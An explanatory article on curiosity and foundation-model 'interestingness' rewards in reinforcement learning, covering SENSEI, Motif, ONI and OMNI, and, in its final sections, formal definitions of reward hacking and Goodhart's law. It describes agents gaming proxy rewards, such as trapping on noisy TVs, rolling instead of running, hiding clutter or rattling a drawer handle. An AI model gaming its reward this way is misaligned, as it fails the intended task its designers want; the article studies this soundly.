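# Rewards learned from a model's judgement of what is interesting, and how they diverge from the intended task

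## Why an agent would be rewarded for finding interesting things

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. When rewards are rare, the program needs another reason to explore, so for more than thirty years researchers have also rewarded it for novelty or surprise. Some newer systems base this extra reward on the judgement of a foundation model, a very large neural network that has learned from text and images across the internet and has many uses. The model compares situations the program might get into and picks out the interesting ones. Designers usually reward interest because they want the program to learn to do useful things, but it can earn a high reward by reaching situations the model judges interesting without learning to do any of those things.

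### Learning from reward

The *agent* is the program that learns. The *state* of its environment is a full description of where everything is and how it is moving. The agent usually receives only an *observation*, such as a camera image, which may leave out part of the state. It chooses each action using its *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions given what it has observed so far. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for moving a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state to a reset.

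An agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward. Most algorithms maximise the *discounted return*, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps later adds about 0.37 to the return.

A robot arm learning to open a desk drawer might get a reward of 1 when the drawer is fully open and 0 at all other times. A new policy is close to random, and to earn any reward the arm has to reach the handle, grip it and pull in the right direction for long enough. It will almost never do all of that by accident. The learning algorithm makes actions more likely if they came before better-than-usual returns, but until the arm succeeds, every return is zero. An episode in which the gripper brushed the handle scores the same as one in which the arm never came near it, so the algorithm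 has no basis for making the first more likely.

Rewards of this kind are *sparse*, which can make them hard to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put an agent in a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. An agent that learned from that reward alone did not find the goal in any trial.

The designer could instead reward partial progress, such as each centimetre the gripper moves towards the handle. That takes expert work for every new task, and the agent may earn the reward without doing what the designer wants. Dharna and colleagues imagine a robot whose designer wants a clean house but rewards it for minimising visible clutter. The robot could hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets. The *intended task* is what the designer wants the agent to achieve, here a tidy house, whether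 or not any reward captures it. A *proxy reward*, here the clutter score, is one that the agent optimises in place of the intended task because the task is hard to measure or reward directly.

### Paying for novelty by formula

An *intrinsic reward* is a reward for exploring that doesn't depend on success at any task. The agent can maximise it alone or added to a task reward. In the desk example, the hope is that an arm rewarded for new experiences will eventually open the drawer.

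The simplest formula bases the bonus on visit counts. If the agent has been in state s n(s) times, the bonus is 1/n(s) or 1/√n(s), so it shrinks with each return to that state. This works on a small grid, but when the agent sees through a camera, almost no image recurs exactly, so nearly every count stays at one and nearly every image earns the same bonus. Researchers have addressed this with pseudo-counts, which estimate how familiar an image is from its similarity to earlier ones.

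Rewarding prediction error requires no counting. The agent trains a network to predict what it will observe after each action, and its reward is the size of the error. As a situation becomes familiar, the error and the reward shrink, and the agent moves on.

Some things never become familiar, however. The standard example is the *noisy TV*, which shows static or jumps to a random channel whenever the agent presses the remote. The agent can't predict the next picture, so if it maximises prediction error, it has no reason to stop watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the formula and the discovery of this flaw to papers that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. Burda and colleagues tested the problem by adding a television to their nine-room maze, along with an action for changing the channel. Their curious agents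 typically learned to reach the goal every time without the television, but learned far more slowly with it, though some runs eventually succeeded.

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get trapped by randomness even without a television in its environment. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes such an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The agent ended up stepping back and forth between two rooms. The game emulator sometimes repeated its last action at random, so it could never predict which room it would be in after the next step, and it kept earning reward for the error. It averaged 400 points, while an agent with no exploration bonus averaged 2,497.

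*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains the mistake by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of experience and shrinks with more data, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that more data cannot reduce. Prediction error combines the two, so using it as a reward also rewards the agent for encountering randomness.

Random network distillation was an attempt to reward only epistemic uncertainty. It starts with a network with fixed random weights. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's output on whatever the agent observes, and the reward is the difference between their outputs. Because the correct answer depends only on the current observation, randomness in what happens next no longer guarantees an error. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the method averaged 8,152 points, above the average human score of 4,753.

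The method only partly escapes the noisy-TV problem, because each frame of static is a new image. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows it failing in the same way when its input is the picture on the screen. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an agent with this bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television as an agent that used a goal-directed method, though the drop in its success rate was modest, at about 11 per cent against 8 per cent for the other agent. Even without noise, the bonus can reward events that are rare but not worthwhile. Once the *Montezuma* agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments were hard to reach, so they stayed rare in the agent's experience and kept earning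 the bonus.

The best-founded formula is *information gain*, which rewards the agent for how much an observation is expected to teach it about how its world works. It is the total uncertainty about the next observation minus the part that would remain even if the agent knew the rules perfectly. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) approximates this with an agent called Plan2Explore, which trains five small networks to predict the same thing and uses the variance of their predictions as its reward. The predictions differ in unfamiliar territory. They also differ at first in front of a television showing static, but with enough data all five networks predict the same average picture, and the reward falls to zero.

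A recent theoretical result supports this ranking of the formulas. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that might ring one day. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between learning whether the alarm will ever ring and keeping a display that answers button presses with random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule behind the display, so it can learn nothing from it. An agent rewarded for surprise still chooses the display, as does an agent given count bonuses if the run is long enough. An agent rewarded for information gain, with any ordinary discount, chooses to learn about the alarm. The proofs concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, so the choice of the display results from the reward formula rather than the learning algorithm.

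But an agent can learn a great deal that nobody needs to know. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) calls this the curse of curiosity. A realistic environment contains an enormous or infinite amount of information, so an agent that gathers it indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) let Plan2Explore control a simulated robot arm for a million steps in front of a drawer, a sliding cabinet, some buttons, blocks and a ball. It mostly stretched the arm. An agent with random network distillation moved around the middle of the scene and mostly hit the buttons, which were located there. Neither behaviour was entirely useless, since a stretching arm occasionally closes the cabinet or pushes a block off the table. But there are many arm positions to learn about and only one drawer, and nothing in the formula favours learning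 about the drawer.

Formulas that reward variety can also reward behaviour the designer doesn't want. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) tested METRA, an algorithm that rewards an agent for learning many distinguishable skills that carry it far from where it began. With this reward, a simulated cheetah learns to roll in all directions. It rolled more than half the time when it had direct readings of its own position and posture, and flipped over in more than 70 per cent of episodes when it had only images. Rolling in many directions satisfies the reward for variety, but a designer who wanted a running robot would expect it to damage the machine.

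Even so, formulas often do surprisingly well. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games with prediction error as the only reward. The agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the games, depending on how they encoded the screen. The researchers had removed the signal that marks the end of an episode because it gives away the task. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every moment alive is enough to produce a high score. Their explanation is that game designers place novelty along the route they want players to take. In *Breakout*, each brick the ball knocks out makes the remaining pattern more complicated and harder to predict, so an agent that seeks prediction error also scores points. If that is right, the agents did well largely because of how the games were designed, whereas nobody has arranged an ordinary desk so that the least predictable thing to do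 is also the most useful.

Researchers still use formulas to measure what is interesting. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a robot system that gathers training images using a curiosity signal from its own predictive model. The system is meant to produce a better vision model, so informative experience is close to what the designers want.

### Letting a model judge

Better formulas can reduce the problem of noise. Relevance is harder because it depends on what people might want done, which is why a drawer is a better subject than an arm position. For this reason, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* for a different kind of reward. They were working on open-ended learning, in which an agent keeps acquiring skills indefinitely and something has to choose what it practises next. They started from learning progress, a formula that favours tasks on which the agent's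 success rate is changing. It filters out tasks that are hopeless or already mastered, but not the endless supply of tasks that are learnable but pointless. Their example is an agent that forever rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations.

Researchers have tried many times to quantify novelty, diversity or interest. Some argue that optimising these measures has repeatedly produced output that scores well but misses the goal, and they blame quantification itself. They cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." People can recognise an interesting problem without a formula, much as Justice Potter Stewart said of another hard-to-define quality, "I know it when I see it." People also write constantly about what they find interesting or boring, so a foundation model trained on that writing should have picked up the same sense. The designer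 can then ask the model what is interesting instead of trying to define it.

*Foundation Models for Semantic Novelty in Reinforcement Learning*, by Gupta, Karkus and colleagues, computes an intrinsic reward from the internal representations of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, so novelty depends more on what a scene contains than on its pixels. A formula still determines what is rewarded, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave that decision to a foundation model. An intrinsic reward based on a foundation model's judgements of what is interesting is an *interestingness reward*, and the model that makes the judgements is the *judge*.

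Early evidence supported the claim that foundation models have absorbed some of the human sense of what is interesting. In a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*, Zhang and colleagues mixed 15 worthwhile tasks with 90 repetitive ones (collect two pieces of wood, collect three) and 1,023 that the agent could not do. The agent learned 9 of the 15 when guided by learning progress alone, and 14 when the language model GPT-3 also filtered out the boring tasks.

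But GPT-3 was only sorting a list. The agent was rewarded for completing tasks, and nothing in the set-up pushed it towards things that GPT-3 would wrongly label interesting. The formulas had failed under that kind of pressure, when an agent searched for whatever scored highest. If they failed because they were crude, a judge with a richer idea of interest should do better. But they may have failed because a hard enough search will find cases where any fixed measure departs from its purpose. In that case, a judge's verdicts would be open to the same failure once an agent was rewarded for maximising them.

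The argument for using a judge does not settle whether the judge stays reliable once a system is trained against it. Citing Goodhart's law, Zhang and colleagues expect any model to show pathologies once it becomes the target of optimisation. A task generator trained to score well with the judge might in time make the judge a poor guide to what is interesting. They propose correcting the judge with new human feedback as often as necessary, but leave that for future work. Dharna and colleagues have since collected cases from across machine learning that give some support to this concern. Reward-gaming persists with foundation models, and in some of the cases the models' abilities made it worse.

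## How a model's verdicts become a reward

A foundation model produces text, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number at every step, often for millions of steps. Querying the model at each step would usually cost too much and take too long. Most designers therefore query it about a sample of situations, train a much smaller network to predict its verdicts, and use that network's output as the agent's reward. Others use the verdicts only to decide what the agent practises. The agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes only if the verdicts feed into its reward.

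### From pairs of images to a score

SENSEI works from images, and its exploration reward does not depend on any task. Its judge labels images from an earlier recording, and networks trained on those labels give the agent feedback as it explores. Sancaktar and colleagues describe the judge as an "artificial caregiver" that gives feedback on which scenes seem interesting during exploration, although the judge does not label the images the agent encounters then.

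Plan2Explore, the information-gain agent from the previous section, makes the recording. On the simulated desk, a benchmark called Robodesk, it records more images of the arm stretching than of the arm touching something. The judge can compare only what Plan2Explore did. If Plan2Explore never stacks blocks, the judge never labels a stack, and the later networks have to extrapolate how interesting one would be.

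The judge is GPT-4, used as a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. It receives two images and a question about which is more interesting, and it answers with a single digit for the first, the second, both or "no clue". The researchers collected labels for 200,000 pairs from the desk and 100,000 pairs from each of two levels in MiniHack, a set of small game levels based on the dungeon game *NetHack*. In one level the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a staircase. In the other it has to find a key and open a chest with it.

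Because a single view of the desk can hide the object that matters, the researchers showed GPT-4 each desk pair from two camera angles. They kept the pair only if the two answers matched, which left 139,409 pairs, or about 70 per cent. The rate of agreement gives a rough idea of how noisy the verdicts were, but a different version of GPT-4 handled each angle, so the viewpoint can't explain all of the disagreement. At the prices the researchers report, labelling the desk pairs twice comes to about $1,200.

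The researchers also selected and edited the images the judge saw. They chose the desk pairs with a hand-built oracle, a set of rules that reads the simulator's true state, so that enough pairs would contrast an interesting image with a dull one. They think a larger random sample would make the oracle unnecessary. In MiniHack, GPT-4 sometimes refused to answer because of a content violation. The researchers suspected it took the character's horned helmet for satanic imagery, so they redrew every character as a tourist in a Hawaiian shirt. GPT-4 also confused the entrance staircase with the exit, so they replaced the entrance with plain floor.

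The next step turns the labels into numbers. The reward model takes one image and outputs a score, r. For any two images A and B, the scores imply a probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Training adjusts the network so that these probabilities fit the judge's answers. The loss for each pair is the cross-entropy, −ln P, where P is the probability the network gives to the judge's actual choice. Suppose the network scores an image of the gripper on the drawer handle at 2.0 and an image of the arm in mid-air at 0.5. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82, as the probability that the judge prefers the drawer image. If the judge did choose that image, the loss is about 0.20 and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the judge chose the mid-air image, the loss is about 1.70 and training pushes the scores in the opposite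 direction, with a gradient more than four times as large.

Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the same answer equally well. The labels therefore don't set a zero point below which a scene counts as boring, or show *how much* more interesting one image is than another. If the judge picks the drawer over the bare arm 82 per cent of the time, the gap between the scores settles near 1.5. If it always picks the drawer, a larger gap always fits better, so the gap grows until training ends or the network can't separate the images further. A large gap can therefore come from a mild but consistent preference. But an agent that adds up rewards treats the gap as an amount, and will give up several mildly interesting moments for one with a high score.

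In example recordings, the scores rose where a person might expect. In the MiniHack level with the locked door, the score jumped just before the agent picked up the key and rose again when the agent stood at the door with it. On the desk, the score rose as the arm opened the drawer or pushed the blocks.

### From a score to behaviour

SENSEI's agent learns mostly from imagined futures. It trains a *world model*, a network that compresses each observation into an internal state and predicts how that state will change after each action. The world model also learns to predict the reward model's score from the internal state, so the agent can estimate how interesting an imagined future is without generating an image of it. The policy therefore maximises a prediction of the reward model's score. The reward model is itself a small network that imitates GPT-4's answers, so an error in those answers,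 the imitation or the prediction becomes part of the reward.

The researchers considered another design, in which the world model would render each imagined state as an image for the reward model to score. They rejected it partly because such images can be blurred or show things that aren't there. The reward model had been trained only on images from the simulator, so its scores for imagined ones would be unreliable.

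The predicted score is only half of the exploration reward. The other half is an information-gain reward like Plan2Explore's, here the disagreement among eight small networks that predict the next internal state. Call the predicted interest i and the disagreement d. SENSEI combines them with a rule that has two modes:

reward = α₁·i + β₁·d, if i is at least Q

reward = α₂·i + β₂·d, if i is below Q

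Q is a quantile of predicted interest. On the desk it is the 75th percentile, so about a quarter of the states in the agent's training data count as interesting enough to explore from. SENSEI estimates Q from each batch of training data and smooths the estimate over time. If the agent spends more time in interesting states, Q rises.

In the main desk experiment, the weights below Q were 1 for interest and 0 for disagreement, so the agent could increase its reward only by finding something more interesting. Above Q, the weight on interest fell to 0.1 and the weight on disagreement rose to 1. An arm in mid-air would therefore get the most reward by heading for something like the drawer. Once gripping the handle raised the predicted interest above Q, it would get the most reward by trying movements whose results it couldn't yet predict. In MiniHack, the researchers set Q at the 90th percentile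 and kept a small weight on disagreement, 0.1 or 0.05, below it.

The switch is there because the reward model scores an image on what it shows, so the interestingness reward stays the same however often the agent sees that image. Without the information-gain reward, the agent tends to settle at the first interesting things it finds. The researchers also tried six fixed weightings of the two rewards, and none did better than the switch.

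During a million steps at the desk, SENSEI's agent interacted with most of the objects more often than Plan2Explore's did. Its world model was also meant to be useful afterwards. In both MiniHack levels, an agent learned the task faster when it started with the world model from 500,000 steps of SENSEI's exploration than when it started with Plan2Explore's or from scratch. This test is closer to the intended task than a count of interactions, because the agent has to open the door or the chest to succeed.

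### Scoring messages in *NetHack*

SENSEI took its labelling and fitting steps from *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier system for text. *Motif* trained agents to play *NetHack*, in which a player explores a dungeon that is different in every game. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the game's screens carry a short message about what happened, such as "The door opens." The judge, a 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2, compared pairs of these messages without being shown the dungeon or the agent's actions.

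The messages came from an existing agent that had trained for a billion steps to maximise the game's score. The researchers recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps, so the recordings ranged from clumsy to fairly competent play, and they repeated the whole process ten times. For each pair, the judge first summarised its knowledge of *NetHack* and analysed the two messages, then chose the first, the second or neither. The researchers allowed "neither" so that the judge would not have to guess when it was unsure. In the loss, this answer counts as half a vote for each message, which pulls their scores together.

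The reward model's score for a message m does not go straight to the agent. Motif pays

r(m) / N(m)^β, if r(m) is at least ε

and nothing otherwise. N(m) is how often the message has appeared so far in the episode, and β controls how quickly its value drops. With β at 1, for example, a message with a score of 1.5 would pay 1.5 the first time, 0.75 the second and 0.5 the third. The count starts again with each new episode. Klissarov's team wanted to encourage variety and to stop the agent from fixating on objects that it couldn't use.

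Under the rule, a message is a repeat only if its wording is identical, so "$ - 2 gold pieces" and "$ - 4 gold pieces" have separate counts. SENSEI instead handles repetition through the agent's uncertainty, which falls as the agent learns what will happen, however the scene is described.

The threshold ε removes low scores, which Motif treats as mostly noise from an imperfect judge. The threshold has to be relative because the pairwise formula does not fix a zero point for the scores. Motif subtracts the average score in its labelled data, divides by the standard deviation and sets the threshold at a chosen quantile. All messages below the threshold earn the same reward. If "you are starving" and "you bump into a wall" both fall below it, the agent is rewarded equally for either, even if the judge consistently ranked starving lower.

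An agent trained on this reward alone reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues attribute part of the success to the kind of event the judge prefers. Opening a door achieves nothing by itself, but it often precedes a discovery, so rewarding it gives the agent useful feedback earlier. Opening the door helps only if the agent then goes through it, but the agent receives the reward as soon as the message appears.

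### Learning the reward during training

Motif needs varied recordings before training begins, and the researchers got theirs from an agent that was already learning from the game's score. A designer who uses a model as the judge because no such reward exists may have no way to make these recordings. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*. Their system, ONI, collects labels and trains the reward model while the agent plays *NetHack*.

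The agent takes about 30,000 steps a second, far more than a language model can label, so the model runs on a separate machine and labels messages without pausing the game. New messages join a queue, and the model labels the most recent one first. In a typical run of two billion steps, lasting about 20 hours, a small version of Llama 3.1 labelled around 810,000 messages, or 0.04 per cent of the agent's observations.

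The researchers compared three ways to turn the labels into a reward. In the simplest, the judge says whether a message is helpful for making progress, and the answer is stored in a table. Helpful messages get a reward of 1, and messages not yet in the table get no reward. The second method trains a network on the same kind of answers and gives a reward of 1 when the network's estimated probability of "helpful" exceeds 0.5, so it can also reward messages the judge has never seen. The third uses the judge's preferences between pairs, as Motif does, but replaces Motif's fixed average and standard deviation with running estimates.

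The yes-or-no network matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle character, where it still did well. The pairwise version did no better, even though it can reward a rare treasure more than a few coins and the yes-or-no network can't. The lookup table came close to both. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the same few messages recur early in the game, so an agent needs little more than a list of the good ones. When they discarded 99 per cent of the labels, the table's performance collapsed while the network's barely changed. The network is useful with so few labels because it generalises, but generalising also leads it to reward messages the judge never approved.

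Learning the reward during training changes how an agent might exploit it. SENSEI and Motif fix the reward model before the agent starts. If the agent then finds a kind of observation that was absent from the recordings and happens to score highly, nothing corrects the score. ONI sends the judge recent messages from the agent's play, so the judge is likely to soon label any new message the agent starts producing repeatedly. These labels can correct the small network's errors in imitating the judge, but not the judge's own errors. If the judge labels a useless message as helpful, more labels only train the network to reward it more reliably.

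### Using verdicts to choose what to practise

In OMNI, by contrast, the judge's verdicts affect only how often the agent is given each task. Zhang and colleagues start with a list of tasks and a way of checking whether the agent has completed each one. The agent is told which task to attempt and receives a reward of 1 if it succeeds.

For each task, the system keeps two running averages of the agent's success rate, one that responds quickly to recent results and one that lags behind. It measures learning progress as the gap between them, adjusted to give more weight to tasks the agent rarely completes. The gap counts in either direction, so a task also gets more practice when the agent is forgetting how to do it. The judge then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring, and the system multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and uses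 them as the probabilities of choosing each task.

The multiplication has a large effect. Suppose that in the simplified *Minecraft* experiment learning progress were equal on the 15 worthwhile and 90 repetitive tasks, and zero on the impossible ones. The agent would spend 86 per cent of its practice on the repetitive tasks without the judge's verdicts, and about 0.6 per cent with correct verdicts.

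Unlike the other judges' prompts, OMNI's also includes the tasks the agent already does well. The judge predicts what people would find interesting to learn next, so a task can become boring once the agent has mastered something similar. SENSEI's judge compares two images and Motif's compares two messages, both with no record of what the agent has done before. Those systems have to account for familiarity outside the judge, SENSEI with its information-gain reward and Motif with its message count.

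OMNI's arrangement makes the judge much harder to game. In SENSEI, the agent is rewarded for reaching any state the reward model scores as interesting, so training makes it more likely to reach states the model overrates. In OMNI, an agent told to collect wood is rewarded only for collecting it, not for making the scene look interesting. If the judge is wrong about a task, the agent practises something pointless or rarely practises something useful, but it has no incentive to seek out the judge's mistakes.

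The judge's mistakes can still affect which tasks the agent practises. Among the tasks the judge approves, the system favours those with the most learning progress, so the agent can spend a lot of practice on a pointless task that the judge overrates and the agent keeps improving at. The agent can also exploit a faulty test of success, as it could with any task reward. And the protection lasts only while nothing is trained to get the judge's approval. A task generator trained to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting, which Zhang and colleagues worry about, would bring back the incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes.

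Rewarding real success requires a list of tasks and a reliable test for each. That is feasible on a desk with six or seven objects, and Robodesk already comes with such a list. SENSEI is meant for situations where nobody has written one, so it can't use real success as its reward.

### What the judge is asked

SENSEI's reward has no written task list, but its desk prompt comes close to being one. The model must choose which image is more interesting "in terms of the showcased behavior", and the criteria are holding an object, pushing an object or a button, opening the drawer, or objects in an interesting arrangement such as a stack. Robodesk's tasks include pushing buttons, opening the drawer, lifting and moving blocks, and stacking them. According to the prompt, an image is probably not interesting if the robot is "just stretching your arm without interactions", which is what Plan2Explore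 mostly did. The MiniHack prompt describes finding items and exploring new rooms as crucial to success, and the model must choose which state is more "interesting and useful".

With these prompts, a good result could mean that GPT-4 can judge what is interesting, or only that it can check an image against a list. To test this, the researchers removed the list in a version they call SENSEI General. They showed GPT-4 one picture of the desk and asked it to describe the scene, identify the agent and suggest what would be useful and interesting to explore. They then put its answer before each pair of images in the prompt and asked which image was more interesting.

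GPT-4's list was similar to the hand-written one. It suggested grasping and moving the objects, pressing buttons to see what happened, stacking, and sorting by colour. In a million steps of exploration, SENSEI General interacted with the relevant objects about as often as the original version, and it interacted with objects more often overall than Plan2Explore or random network distillation. On three example episodes, reward models trained with the two prompts gave scores that rose and fell together. With only three runs of each system, the experiment could have missed a modest difference between the prompts, but the hand-written list was clearly not the main reason for SENSEI's success.

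However, the designer's intent is easy to guess from the desk scene. GPT-4 recognised the scene as "designed for testing robotic manipulation", and an arm in front of a few blocks and buttons makes the intended task fairly clear. The general version also learned from the same desk recordings. If its image pairs were the ones the hand-built oracle had selected, as seems likely, some of the designers' knowledge still reached the reward through that selection. The lists also differed in places. GPT-4 suggested moving the arm around the table without knocking over objects, while several of Robodesk's tasks require the robot to push a block off the table.

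In a second comparison, from Motif, the hints made more difference. Motif's normal prompt mentions a few goals that are useful in *NetHack*: maximising the score, killing monsters, collecting gold and going down the dungeon. With a prompt that contained no information about the game, Llama 2 still produced a reward that led to good scores, so it had inferred reasonable goals without the hints. Adding the single sentence of hints improved the scores significantly.

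A designer can also use the prompt to ask for a particular style of play. When Klissarov's team told the judge to prefer agents that maximise their gold, the agent collected 106 per cent more gold than with the unaltered prompt. A request for combat raised the number of kills by 150 per cent, and a request to go down the dungeon raised descents by 17 per cent. However, a judge can interpret such requests loosely. When asked for combat, it favoured messages associated with fighting, whether or not the agent was winning. The highest-scoring messages included "You hit the newt", but also "You miss the newt" and "You see here a jackal corpse".

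Rewording a prompt can change an agent's behaviour even when the meaning stays almost the same. A reworded version of Motif's prompt made no significant difference to the game score, but it completely changed how the agent went about finding the Oracle character, which a designer comparing the two prompts would have had little reason to expect.

SENSEI's most demanding test of a general prompt was in *Pokémon Red*, a role-playing game in which the player catches and trains creatures to beat a series of gym leaders. The agent played from pixels, and this time its reward combined SENSEI's exploration reward with rewards from the game. Sancaktar (2025) reports that it was the only agent to win the first gym badge within two million steps. Plan2Explore failed, and so did Dreamer, the algorithm SENSEI is built on, even though Dreamer was learning from the game's rewards. The judge's verdicts evidently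 helped, but because the agent also received game rewards, we can't tell how far it would have got on the verdicts alone. *Pokémon Red* is also among the most written-about games, so GPT-4 may have been recalling players' guides rather than judging an unfamiliar scene.

The experiment also shows how much the reward depends on the recordings. The first reward model for *Pokémon Red* could not distinguish the gym from a museum, which doesn't matter for progress. The researchers trained a second model after a new round of labelling, and it could. Its scores also dropped during a battle as poison weakened the agent's creature, and peaked when the agent beat a rival trainer. Sancaktar and colleagues had proposed such rounds, with labels for images from SENSEI's own exploration, to reach more complex behaviour than Plan2Explore's recordings contain. In each round, the judge's new labels can correct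 the scores for places the agent has newly reached, but between rounds the agent still maximises the output of a fixed reward model.

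## What it means for the reward and the task to diverge

An interestingness reward can lead an agent away from the intended task in several ways, and a better judge would fix only some of them. SENSEI and Motif both involve five things that are easy to confuse: what people find interesting, the judge's answers, the reward model's outputs, the total of those outputs over an episode, and the agent's success at the intended task. Errors can enter at each step from one to the next.

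- The judge may disagree with people. Motif's judge had a general bias towards longer messages, as Klissarov and colleagues noticed.
- The reward model may not match the judge. If the recordings contain no stacked blocks, its score for a stack is a guess.
- The total may favour behaviour that nobody would call interesting. An agent with the key can earn more by staying beside the chest than by opening it, because opening it ends the episode.
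- A high total may not mean success. An arm that slides the desk's cabinet back and forth is doing something interesting, but the task is complete only when the cabinet is fully open.

In the SENSEI paper, Sancaktar and colleagues report that Plan2Explore often opened the cabinet fully by stretching the arm against it, while moving it left and right did not necessarily earn task reward. Objects that fell off the table sometimes landed in the bin by chance, which also counted as a success. Even so, SENSEI collected more task rewards than Plan2Explore on most of the desk's tasks, although neither agent was learning from them. Interesting behaviour and success mostly went together on this desk, but either could occur without the other.

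### When a proxy is hackable

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward in a way that fails or harms the intended task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of when this is possible. Let J_proxy(π) be the average return of a policy π under the proxy reward. Let J_true(π) be its average return under a reward that measures the intended task correctly, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

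J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if changing from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies the agent could have.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. Suppose the designer rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom. As long as the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, it can't raise its reward by switching to a set with fewer rooms, so the proxy reward is unhackable. If the designer rewards only the attic, the robot can raise its reward by cleaning the attic instead of the bedroom and the kitchen, which leaves the house dirtier. As a rough rule, a designer can leave out details if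 together they matter less than any one of the details that remain, but applying this rule requires knowing what the omitted details are worth.

The rule also fails when the robot can act at random, as most learning agents do. An invented example with a robot arm and a drawer shows why.

| Policy | Average interestingness return | Episodes that end with the drawer open |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches the arm | 0 | 0% |
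| Rattles the drawer handle | 80 | 20% |
| Opens the drawer | 100 | 100% |

Both columns rank the three policies in the same order, so switching from one to another never raises the return while lowering the success rate. Switching from a mixture of them can. Suppose that partway through training the agent opens the drawer in half its episodes and stretches the arm in the other half, for an average return of 50 and a success rate of 50 per cent. If it then rattles the handle in every episode, its return rises to 80 and its success rate falls to 20 per cent.

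Ranking the behaviours in the right order is therefore not enough to rule out every harmful switch of this kind. Rattling succeeds 20 per cent of the time, so its return would also have to be exactly 20. With any other return, some mixture of stretching and opening would have a higher success rate but a lower return than rattling, or a lower success rate but a higher return.

Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies that can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return or ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. The drawer agent has to remember which behaviour it picked at the start of the episode, but the theorem also covers agents that respond only to the current state. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic,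 does not avoid the problem.

For a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of the true reward. If rattling and opening both earned 100 in the table, no switch among the three policies could raise the return and lower the success rate. But an unhackable proxy can still fail the intended task. With this one, the agent would have no reason to open the drawer instead of rattling the handle. A constant reward is also unhackable, and the agent can't learn anything from it.

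An interestingness reward is unlikely to rank every possible policy exactly as task success does, so for practical purposes all such rewards are hackable. Skalse and colleagues say the same of learned rewards in general. They recommend using these rewards to find a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before deploying it.

They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict. One pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, however little true reward is lost and however unlikely the agent is to switch from one policy to the other. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts policies that do very well on the true reward and badly on the proxy. Most of those are harmless because training on the proxy is unlikely to find them. For example, an agent trained to wash dishes won't learn to solve climate change. The exception is simple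 behaviour that serves the task but earns little proxy reward. An agent may behave this way early in training, leading the designer to trust the proxy, and then stop as the proxy return rises.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later, stricter definition of a hackable proxy. It points out that maximising the exact negative of the true reward would certainly lower the true reward, but nobody would have considered that negative a reasonable proxy. It also argues that an agent can fall short of the best possible result without hacking. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference policy.

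By that standard the reward in the drawer table is safe, because the policy with the highest return opens the drawer every time. But this is reassuring only if training reaches that policy. An agent that settles on rattling the handle opens the drawer less often than it used to. The newer definition describes the result of perfect optimisation, so the older one, which covers any step training might take on the way, is closer to the situation of someone watching a real agent learn.

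### Goodhart's law at each step

Neither definition explains how an agent would come to make a harmful switch. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) is more useful for that. It distinguishes four ways in which optimising a measure can break its connection to a goal, and each fits some of the steps between human interest and success at the task better than others.

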